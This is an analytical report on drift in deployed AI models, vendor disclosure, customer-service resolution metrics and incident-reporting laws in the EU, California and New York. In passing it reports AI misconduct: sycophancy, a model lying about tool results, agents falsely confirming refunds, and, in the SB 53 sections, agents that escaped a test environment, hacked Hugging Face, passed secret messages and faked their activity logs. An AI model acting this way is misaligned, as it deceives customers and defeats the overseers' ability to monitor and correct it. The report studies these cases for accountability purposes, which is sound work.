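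xAI has had its own problems with changes outside the weights. In May 2025, its Grok chatbot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and monitor the bot around the clock. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI attributed this to an update in code separate from the underlying model, which it said had been live for 16 hours. In both cases, a customer who had checked only the model's version number would have found nothing different.

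### How the promises have held up

Anthropic's 2025 promises mostly covered the layer that had just failed, and its account of the 2026 problems contains some evidence that those promises helped. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the software running the models were working properly, although it does not credit the new checks for this. But the changes that caused the problems were in Claude Code itself, and Anthropic's tests again failed at first to reproduce what users reported.

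OpenAI's August 2026 update is a fair test of its promises about GPT-4o, and the result on disclosure is mixed. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announces more focused answers, better factual accuracy and new protections for teenagers. It links to the system card, where OpenAI disclosed that the new version did worse on tests of self-harm, gore and sexual content, but the announcement itself does not mention those results.

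OpenAI's decision to release Sol is harder to judge. In 2025, the company said it would block a launch on other evidence even if A/B tests looked good. In 2026, it released Sol despite the self-harm regression, relying partly on experiments with live users. On a strict reading, that is the practice it had promised to change. But OpenAI used the 2026 experiments to look for bad replies, whereas the 2025 test had mostly shown whether users liked the model.

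### One name for several models

After that update, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" covered two versions. Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version, while ChatGPT's Chat tab used the August version, which OpenAI had tuned for everyday conversation. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month in its system card.

Readers can easily apply a result to the wrong version of a model. OpenAI reports that, on demanding questions about finance, medicine and law, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. An accountancy firm that uses GPT-5.6 Sol through ChatGPT Work has the July version, which the comparison does not cover.

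Even the name and the month don't fully identify what a user gets, because the August update added a slider for how much the model reasons before it answers. This effort setting can noticeably affect quality, as the Claude Code complaints showed. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings and its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest, so the two sets of results apply to different ways of using the same weights.

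Successive models can also share one name, as the three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant do. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the original failed 16.4% of the time, the May version 1.1% and the June version 3.0%, so a failure rate cited for GPT-5.5 Instant without a date could be wrong by a factor of about 15.

OpenAI has continued both practices. It lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for Luna dated 29 October, about five weeks after it published Luna's first safety results. In November, MacRumors (2026) reported a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for the Chat tab.

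Vendors have good reasons to tune models separately for each product. A coding agent doesn't benefit from a friendlier tone, and leaving Codex alone in August spared its users an unnecessary change. A shared name is also simpler for people who don't care about versions. But OpenAI could keep the name and show a date beside it in each product, so that users who report or read about a fault know which model is involved.

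### Variation while one model is in service

Behaviour also varies while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues measured weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and compared the variation within each deployment with the changes between models. The median variation across categories was greater within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, variation was greater between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

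OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, and Williams and colleagues warn that these changes confound the comparison. Some of the variation within "GPT-5" may therefore come from OpenAI's changes, and some from changes in what people asked. For example, the GPT-5 sample runs from August to November, when many students go back to school.

Chance probably contributes too. The team's sample for GPT-5 contained about 200,000 conversations over roughly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if spread evenly. At that volume, a misbehaviour with a constant rate of 30 per 100,000 would produce about four flags a week. By chance alone, about one week in five would have two flags or fewer, and one in four would have six or more. The published weekly rates have error bars, but Williams and colleagues don't describe removing this noise from the comparison of medians.

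Even with these caveats, the finding weakens any claim based on data from a short period. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4, including the one turn in 480 in which the model lied about tools, come from two weeks in March 2026. The rate in June could have been quite different with the same weights. Similarly, a developer that reports a 30% fall in misrepresented work after an upgrade should show that the rate was not already changing that much from month to month.

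By the same reasoning, an operator should check how much the weekly failure rate varied under the old model before blaming a new one for an increase.

### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders have tried to measure drift since the early days of ChatGPT. The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first edition of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

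The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the scores fell from almost perfect to almost zero, although neither version could reliably tell whether a number was prime. The June version had also begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the study ran the code without removing them, so code that failed to run was not necessarily worse than before.

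The objection explains much of the collapse, but perhaps not all of it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime to the test, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. A change in behaviour can also do damage without any loss of ability. If an operator's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, the code would have failed in June, even though a person could have fixed it by deleting two lines.

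More recent studies have looked at conduct as well as accuracy. In a 2026 test of a single API endpoint, Kirgis and colleagues found that the balance of harmful and helpful conduct had reversed after two months, but they compared only two points in time. OpenAI's own rates vary so much from week to week that two measurements can show that behaviour differed, but not whether the change was lasting.

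A stronger study would send the same requests every day and repeat some within the day to measure ordinary randomness. It would compare a pinned version of the model with the one served under the general name, since a change only under the general name would point to new weights. It would also test the model on more than one platform, which might have exposed Anthropic's routing fault. Of 1,000 independent requests to Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. But requests in the same session tended to go to the same servers, so a tester would need many separate sessions to get a fair sample. If all 1,000 requests were sent in one session, almost none or almost all of them could have been misrouted.

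### User complaints as evidence

In all three postmortems, users noticed a real fault that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic says the Claude Code fixes were possible because people sent feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models were not to blame.

Users were much less reliable at identifying the cause. In 2025 the routing fault led some people to report a serious decline while others saw normal service, and both groups were right about their own sessions. In 2026 people complained that Claude had become less intelligent, but the change was in the product around the model, and the weights were the same.

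Complaints can also persist after the known causes are gone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the discontent about Claude on 14 April. By then Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second, and it did not introduce the third until two days later. By Anthropic's timeline, an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none of the three problems that day. Some users may not have installed the fix, and a news report naturally covers the preceding weeks. Anthropic may also have missed a fault. But some of the anger probably came from people who had read about a decline and began to see it in ordinary mistakes.

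Growth in Claude Code's user base could also have raised the number of complaints, so a company should track complaints per active user. Even then, a one-week surge is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a fault is present in one week in 20, and complaints surge in 60% of weeks with a fault and 10% of weeks without one. After one surge, the chance of a fault is 24%. If the surge continues for a second week, and the two weeks are otherwise independent, the chance rises to 65%. Anthropic began investigating in roughly this way in August 2025, when reports grew more frequent and continued.

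Users' praise is a less reliable guide to an agent's quality than their complaints. In April 2025, positive user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and then contributed to OpenAI's decision to release that version. Users have a reason to report code that stops working, but they may well give a thumbs-up to bad advice that agrees with them. A company that relies on user feedback will therefore find broken tools and stray Thai characters sooner than it finds flattery or confident false answers.

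## What companies that build agents on other firms' models disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their postmortems about their own products. A parcel company could instead buy a finished agent from a vendor such as Salesforce, Intercom or HubSpot, which may run it on a large developer's model. These vendors publish much less about false answers and regressions than about how many conversations their agents close.

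### What the AI Agent Index found

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers 30 general-purpose agents that are open to the public and either widely used or made by major companies. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety. Staufer and colleagues filled these in using only public information and did not test how the agents behaved. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

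The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent and not just the model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

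A vendor with an empty field may still have run tests and kept the results private or shown them only to buyers. The companies' silence is weak evidence too, since a busy company might ignore the researchers' email, although a vendor with a published safety report could easily have replied with a link. The team also recorded only information about the agent itself, so a vendor that built on Claude and referred its customers to Anthropic's system card would still have empty safety fields. That rule is strict but fair, because the vendor's prompt, tools and memory can change how the model behaves.

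Even a filled field may contain little information. Entries across the whole index average 14 words. HubSpot, for example, discloses that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but not how the firm did it or what it found. A complete entry also does not make an agent safe. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and it was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own agents, was also among those eight agents.

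The index describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, so it doesn't cover anything vendors have published since.

### Transparency scores for model developers

A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers the companies that train the models. It scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information adequately disclosed. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, according to a summary by the research centre behind the project (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

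The average scores, like safety scores from a changed test, are hard to compare across years, so the fall is weak evidence that companies became less open overall. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several of the others stricter. But some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

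Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best, led by IBM with 95 points. This can be consistent with the Agent Index, in which business agents had the most gaps, because Wan and colleagues scored only companies that train models. The business-focused companies' lead was also especially large on questions about how they built those models, such as where the training data came from. Those answers do little to help the parcel company judge whether its agent will invent a delivery date. Microsoft declined to take part. One unnamed company said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that focus on business customers.

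The indicators cover whether a company publishes a change log, a policy on versions and a summary of user feedback, but none covers how often the model gives false answers in real use. Even a perfect score would therefore not give an operator a failure rate.

### Resolution rates

Vendors of customer-service agents often publish a resolution rate instead of failure rates. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin solved the problem or "does not request more help after Fin answers", according to its *Understanding Fin outcomes*. Intercom calls the second kind an assumed resolution and charges businesses for both kinds, according to Fin's website.

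In July 2026 Intercom changed the denominator it uses to measure Fin's performance. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics*, a help page for Intercom's customers, illustrates the change with a company that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them and resolved 250. It had the opportunity to answer in only 500, because the company had told it to pass certain topics to staff.

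| Measure | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

The resolution rate rises by half even though Fin resolves the same 250 conversations. Intercom's reason is sound, since an agent can't resolve a conversation that it has to hand over. Intercom also let customers switch between the old and new figures for about a month, which is more than model developers usually offer when they change a safety test. But anyone who compared a rate from before July with a later one would see an improvement that hadn't happened. The automation rate is safer for these comparisons because its definition stayed the same.

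Older marketing claims are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, a case study from when Fin ran on Claude, gives an average resolution rate of 51%. The 86% in the title is the best result. The case study also calls it a share of "support volume", which suggests that the denominator is all conversations, not only those in which Fin took part. If the 51% followed the old definition, and a third of Fin's conversations gave it no chance to answer, as in Sher's example, the average would be about 76% under the new definition.

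Zendesk, which sells competing agents, waits longer before it counts a success. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* requires a messaging conversation to be inactive for 72 hours and an AI check to confirm that the agent's response was relevant. The wait gives the customer time to object, but the check is a weaker protection because a relevant response can still be false.

### How a resolved conversation can contain a false answer

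If the parcel agent tells a customer that a £40 refund is on its way when the refund tool has failed, the customer may reply "Ok thanks", which Intercom's *Fin pricing* gives as an example of a confirmed resolution. The conversation then looks like a success because the customer believed the false answer and stopped asking.

Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. This corrects some of these errors, but the rule as worded doesn't cover a customer who phones instead or one who never notices that the money is missing.

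Staff may also correct an error without affecting the count. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's customer forum, a user complained about how the company assumes that conversations are resolved. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told customers at an event that a conversation wouldn't count as resolved by Fin if an employee replied after Fin did. It does count, unless the customer asks for further help. If an employee corrects the false £40 promise before the customer complains, the conversation can therefore still count as resolved by Fin.

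Improving the agent can lower its resolution rate. Suppose the agent resolves 250 of 500 conversations, but 30 of those 250 contain a false refund confirmation. The company fixes the fault, so the agent now admits that the refund failed and passes those 30 customers to staff. The resolution rate drops from 50% to 44%, and a manager who saw only that rate might well undo the fix.

Pricing can add to the problem. Salesforce introduced pay-per-resolution pricing for its Agentforce Help Agent in July 2026, and one of its executives said this meant "our success is directly tied to our customers’ success". That is true if a resolution means that the customer's problem is solved. If the contract also counts customers who stop replying, the vendor earns money when the agent falsely confirms a refund and the customer leaves, but nothing when the agent admits it can't help and hands the customer over.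 Intercom has partly removed this incentive for Fin by also charging for some handovers that the operator has set up in advance.

Resolution rates are still useful for planning staff numbers, since no employee has to handle a conversation that day if the agent closes it. To measure quality, the parcel company could draw a random sample of resolved conversations and check every promise against its ledger. If 24 of 200 conversations contained a false promise, the true share would probably lie between 8% and 17%.

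### Accuracy claims, certificates and uptime

Legal research tools are an early case of outsiders testing a vendor's accuracy claim. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In the 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, meaning that an answer was false or cited a source that did not support it.

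LexisNexis's claim and the study's result could both be accurate, because a link can lead to a real judgment even when the sentence beside it misstates what the judge decided. But a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" would probably have expected the sentence to be right too. The study doesn't give an error rate for ordinary legal work, because some of its questions were chosen to be difficult, including some with false premises. The products have also changed since 2024, so the percentages don't show how accurate the current versions are.

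Outsiders would find it harder to test a customer-service agent. Anyone with access to case law can check a legal answer, but only the parcel company's ledger shows whether a refund went out. Outsiders therefore can't confirm Intercom's resolution figures in the same way. An independent tester would need an operator's cooperation or have to build a mock company with its own orders and refunds.

Vendors are much more willing to publish compliance certificates than safety results. Of the 30 agents in the Agent Index, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, but only five had any published internal safety results. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2, which involves an outside audit of how a company protects its systems and data. Such an audit is useful to the parcel company because its agent handles names and addresses, but neither the audit nor an uptime figure shows whether the agent's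 answers are true.

### Operators' surveys and the Sinch figures

Some evidence about failures comes from operators, usually through surveys that vendors pay for. In January 2026, Sinch, which sells infrastructure that companies use to message their customers, surveyed 2,527 executives directly responsible for their organisation's AI communications strategy. According to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*, 74% said their company had rolled back or cancelled a customer agent because of a governance failure. The figure was 81% among those who described their guardrails as "fully mature".

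These figures are the shares of companies that had ever withdrawn an agent, not failure rates. A company that took one agent offline for an afternoon may count the same as one that abandoned agents altogether. Most respondents hadn't abandoned them. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that nearly two-thirds had agents running and 98% were increasing their investment in AI. If the 74% covers all respondents, at least about 40% had withdrawn an agent and still had one in service.

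The two news reports also differ on what caused 22% of the rollbacks. IT Brew attributes them to hallucinations that reached real customers, while ITPro attributes them to "hallucinations or brand risks". If ITPro's wording is closer to the question, the share for hallucinations alone could be lower. Exposure of customer data was the most common reason for rollbacks, at 31%.

Sinch's chief product officer told ITPro that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner", which could explain why the rate for mature companies is as high as 81% when good guardrails should prevent failures. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the mature group was reasonably large. Mature companies also differ from the rest by more than seven points, because the 74% includes both groups. If mature companies made up half the sample, the rate for the others would be 67%.

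Sinch's explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. A company withdraws an agent when it has a serious fault and someone finds it. If 90% of companies in both groups had a faulty agent, and mature companies found 90% of the faults while the others found 74%, the rollback rates would be 81% and 67%. The rates would be the same if both groups found 90% of the faults but mature companies had faulty agents more often, at 90% compared with 74% for the others.

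They might do so because they run more agents. If each agent had a 30% chance of a rollback, a company with three agents would have a 66% chance of at least one, and a company with five would have an 83% chance. Causation could also run the other way, if a company builds strong guardrails after a bad failure and then describes them as mature. Sinch's explanation holds only if the other companies miss some faults altogether, because finding the same faults sooner wouldn't increase the number of companies with a rollback.

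Sinch could test its explanation by asking how long each fault lasted and how many customers it affected. If better monitoring explains the gap, the mature companies' faults should be shorter and affect fewer customers. Sinch has an interest in the answer because it sells the kind of communications infrastructure that it argues should provide many of these safeguards.

ChatSee, which sells tools for detecting AI failures, classified more than 10,000 failures of business AI systems and found that fewer than 10% were related to hallucination (ChatSee, 2026). The largest group, 31.1%, was "resolution and escalation breakdowns", in which a system appears to help but never solves the problem. Many of these cases could count as assumed resolutions under a rule like Intercom's.

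Hallucination may still be a serious problem. ChatSee collected the cases from public reports, community complaints, logs and its own research, and warns that the shares are not incident rates in the market. The shares also depend on how analysts classify each case. If the parcel agent promises a refund that is never sent, one analyst could file the case as a hallucination and another as a failed resolution. The mix of sources may also have changed over the years, which could partly explain the 62% rise that ChatSee reports in failures of action since the second quarter of 2024.

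### How a regression in a shared model spreads

Almost all the agents in the Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues warn that one developer's price change, outage or safety regression could therefore cause problems for many products at once.

A regression in a model affects some of the vendors that build on it more than others. Suppose an update makes a model falsely claim success after 4% of tool failures instead of 2%. If a vendor checks each claim against the tool log and blocks 90% of the false ones, its customers would see false claims after 0.4% of tool failures, up from 0.2%. Customers of a vendor with no such check would see them after 4%, up from 2%.

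The operator would struggle to notice such a regression. If tools fail in 150 of the parcel company's 15,000 monthly conversations, a regression that doubles false claims of success raises them from about three a month to six, which could easily be chance. A vendor with 200 customers of that size would see them rise from 600 to 1,200, which would be hard to miss if it measured them. The developer handles even more traffic, but it may not be able to join a customer's separate requests into one task, as Anthropic found in its study of tool calls. The vendor is therefore the most likely to detect the regression, although its public documents are often the least detailed.

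Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose between models from different providers. This gives operators some protection, because they could switch if a model became worse, though they would then have to test the agent again on the new model. HubSpot's Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically, so its operators don't have this option. A backup agent from another vendor may not help if it runs on the same model.

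Operators notice a complete loss of service much faster than a safety regression, because the agent keeps answering after a regression. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) describes a loss of service that Mozilla's chief technology officer cited in a report on open models. In June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Companies that used the model had no warning, but they would have known at once that something was wrong.

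Mozilla, which promotes open models, concludes that companies should be free to leave any supplier. A company that runs an open model on its own machines controls the weights, so no developer can suddenly replace them. But it gives up the monitoring that a developer such as OpenAI runs on its own service, and must check for regressions itself whenever it upgrades.

An operator that stays with a vendor depends on what the vendor passes on. OpenAI's system card for its August 2026 update disclosed the safety regressions, but the announcement left them out. If this happened with a model behind the parcel company's agent, someone at the vendor would have to read the card, work out which results matter for parcel claims and tell the customer. A change log alone wouldn't be enough, because it can show that a model changed but not how the change affected a particular agent. Wan and colleagues also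 ask developers to disclose quantization, the compression of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, for each main sales channel. An operator has reason to ask about this too, since two sellers could offer differently compressed versions under the same name.

Intercom's notice about its resolution rate would be a good example to follow in announcing such changes. Intercom gave dates, explained the reason, applied both definitions of the rate to the same conversations and allowed a period of overlap. A vendor that changes the model behind an agent could run a fixed set of an operator's past conversations through the old and new versions and report the false answers from each. The parcel company could ask for this test in its contract, along with the name of the model, advance warning of any change and the right to keep the old version until it has seen the results.

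## What the law requires to be reported as an incident

A parcel company can require its vendor by contract to report regressions. Incident laws require some companies to report to a public authority, but only for a short list of severe events. That list does not include a false refund promise or an upgrade that doubles the number of false promises.

### The parts of a reporting regime

Incident-reporting rules have six parts: who must report, what event triggers the duty, when the clock starts, how long the company then has, who receives the report, and what becomes public. A weakness in any of them can leave an event unreported or hidden from the public. Suppose an agent deletes a clinic's appointment records. If the law binds only the model's developer, the vendor that saw the deletion in its logs doesn't have to report it. If the trigger is physical injury, nobody has to report the deletion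 unless a patient is injured. If a 72-hour clock starts only when the company decides that a reportable incident has occurred, the report may arrive months later. If the report is confidential, other clinics won't learn about the risk from it.

Four sets of rules matter most for agents in late 2026. In the EU AI Act, *Article 73* covers AI systems in high-risk uses, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. New York's RAISE Act does much the same, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its final version.

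| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | Serious incident; the code of practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
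| Clock starts | Provider becomes aware | Provider becomes aware | Discovery | Determination that an incident occurred (December 2025 wording) |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
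| What becomes public | No routine publication | No routine publication | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report on AI safety risks |
| State in late 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which for a business agent is usually the vendor. A "deployer" is the operator. The provider of a high-risk system has to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. A deployer that spots one has to tell the provider first, then the authority.

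High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and managing critical infrastructure. The parcel company's agent is almost certainly not high-risk. A recruitment agent would be, but if it invented a gap in an applicant's work history, that would be a serious incident only if it led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms the law lists, such as discrimination that breaches EU rules on fundamental rights.

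The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) notes that the deadlines run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. The deadline is 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days for a death. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

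The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for agents because a vendor can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and leave investigators unable to reproduce the failure.

Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how its system performs for as long as it is in use, and some of that data will come from operators. A vendor that does this properly would have something close to the failure rates that its customers lack, but the Act doesn't require it to publish them.

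None of this binds vendors yet. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template when it still expected the duty to apply from August 2026. An amending law then postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

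### General-purpose models in the EU

The reporting duty for general-purpose models was not postponed. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. Any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to carry this risk. The Commission's draft guidance keeps this reporting process separate from the one for high-risk systems, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

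Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting an incident, but a code of practice does. Developers can use the code to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then have to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

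The five-day category is the most relevant to recent agent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

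Milder misbehaviour can fall below the reporting threshold. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that this happened with another OpenAI case, involving a wiki. The article comes from a company that sells AI compliance training, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap. But the definition supports its general point, because an agent can do something its operator never wanted without causing any of the listed harms.

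### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies to companies that have used, or intend to use, more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. That leaves out most vendors, including those that fine-tune a large model that another company trained. The law counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
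- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

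Even a fatal hallucination might not be reportable under SB 53. Suppose an agent invents a drug dose and a patient dies. Nobody has stolen the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The developer could also argue that a wrong answer is not a loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. Under the EU code, the developer would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model played a part in it.

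OpenAI voluntarily published a postmortem on the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic did the same for its infrastructure faults. On the facts they published, neither the update nor the faults would have met California's definition of a reportable incident.

### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has already applied the definition to a real case. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

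Snow's conclusion is easy to accept for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is more debatable for the fourth, because METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53's exception for evaluations is narrower than Mission Local's description suggests. It applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack.

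OpenAI would still have a good defence, because the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law sets no test for this, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has happened. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, so his answer doesn't settle how the state would apply the clause to the faked logs.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would also have required yearly outside audits. Without such audits, the state depends on developers to recognise their own incidents. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

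### What a California report contains and who can read it

By law, a report to the state must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to include the root cause, the model's version or the agent's logs. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

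Residents can't obtain the reports through a public records request. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, federal authorities or other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may leave out what a company considers trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, but if the first summary covers two incidents, the parcel company won't know whether either involved the model behind its agent.

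The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. All frontier developers must report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined. The maximum fine per violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has taken a different approach to the Hugging Face breach. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models. His public statement addressed developers' responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models, not whether OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

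SB 53 also sets out the minimum information that developers must publish with a new model. This includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can publish this information in a system card. The list does not include hallucination rates or comparisons with the previous version, so OpenAI goes beyond what this part of the law requires when it reports safety regressions in its system cards.

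### New York's shorter deadline

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments aligned some key definitions with California's. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for an incident report that California requires.

The most obvious difference is that New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a December 2025 version of the New York law in which the 72 hours began when the developer determined that a critical safety incident had occurred. If that wording still applies, the New York report could be due later than the Californian one. Suppose a developer finds suspicious activity on 1 March and concludes on 21 March that it was a critical safety incident. The New York report would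 be due by 24 March. If California treated 1 March as the date of discovery, its report would be due by 16 March.

New York can fine repeat offenders more. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The law firm Fisher Phillips says a new office in the Department of Financial Services will register developers and publish yearly reports on AI safety risks. Those reports could be more informative for operators than California's summary, but the first has not been published yet.

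Developers could meet the incident reporting requirements of both laws by following federal rules instead. Davis Polk explains that the New York office can approve a federal standard as an alternative for incident reporting. SB 53 has a similar clause, which could let a developer comply through a federal rule that doesn't require any report to California.

The federal government has started to build a process for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process.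 The demand came before there were rules on which events developers must report and to whom.

### Voluntary databases

Public databases cannot require anyone to report incidents. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, usually with links to news coverage, and the OECD's monitor finds cases in the news, as it did when DPD's chatbot swore. The OECD has also drawn up a common reporting framework, a set of fields that authorities in different countries can use to describe incidents in the same way. The European Commission says it wants its approach to align with both the monitor and the framework.

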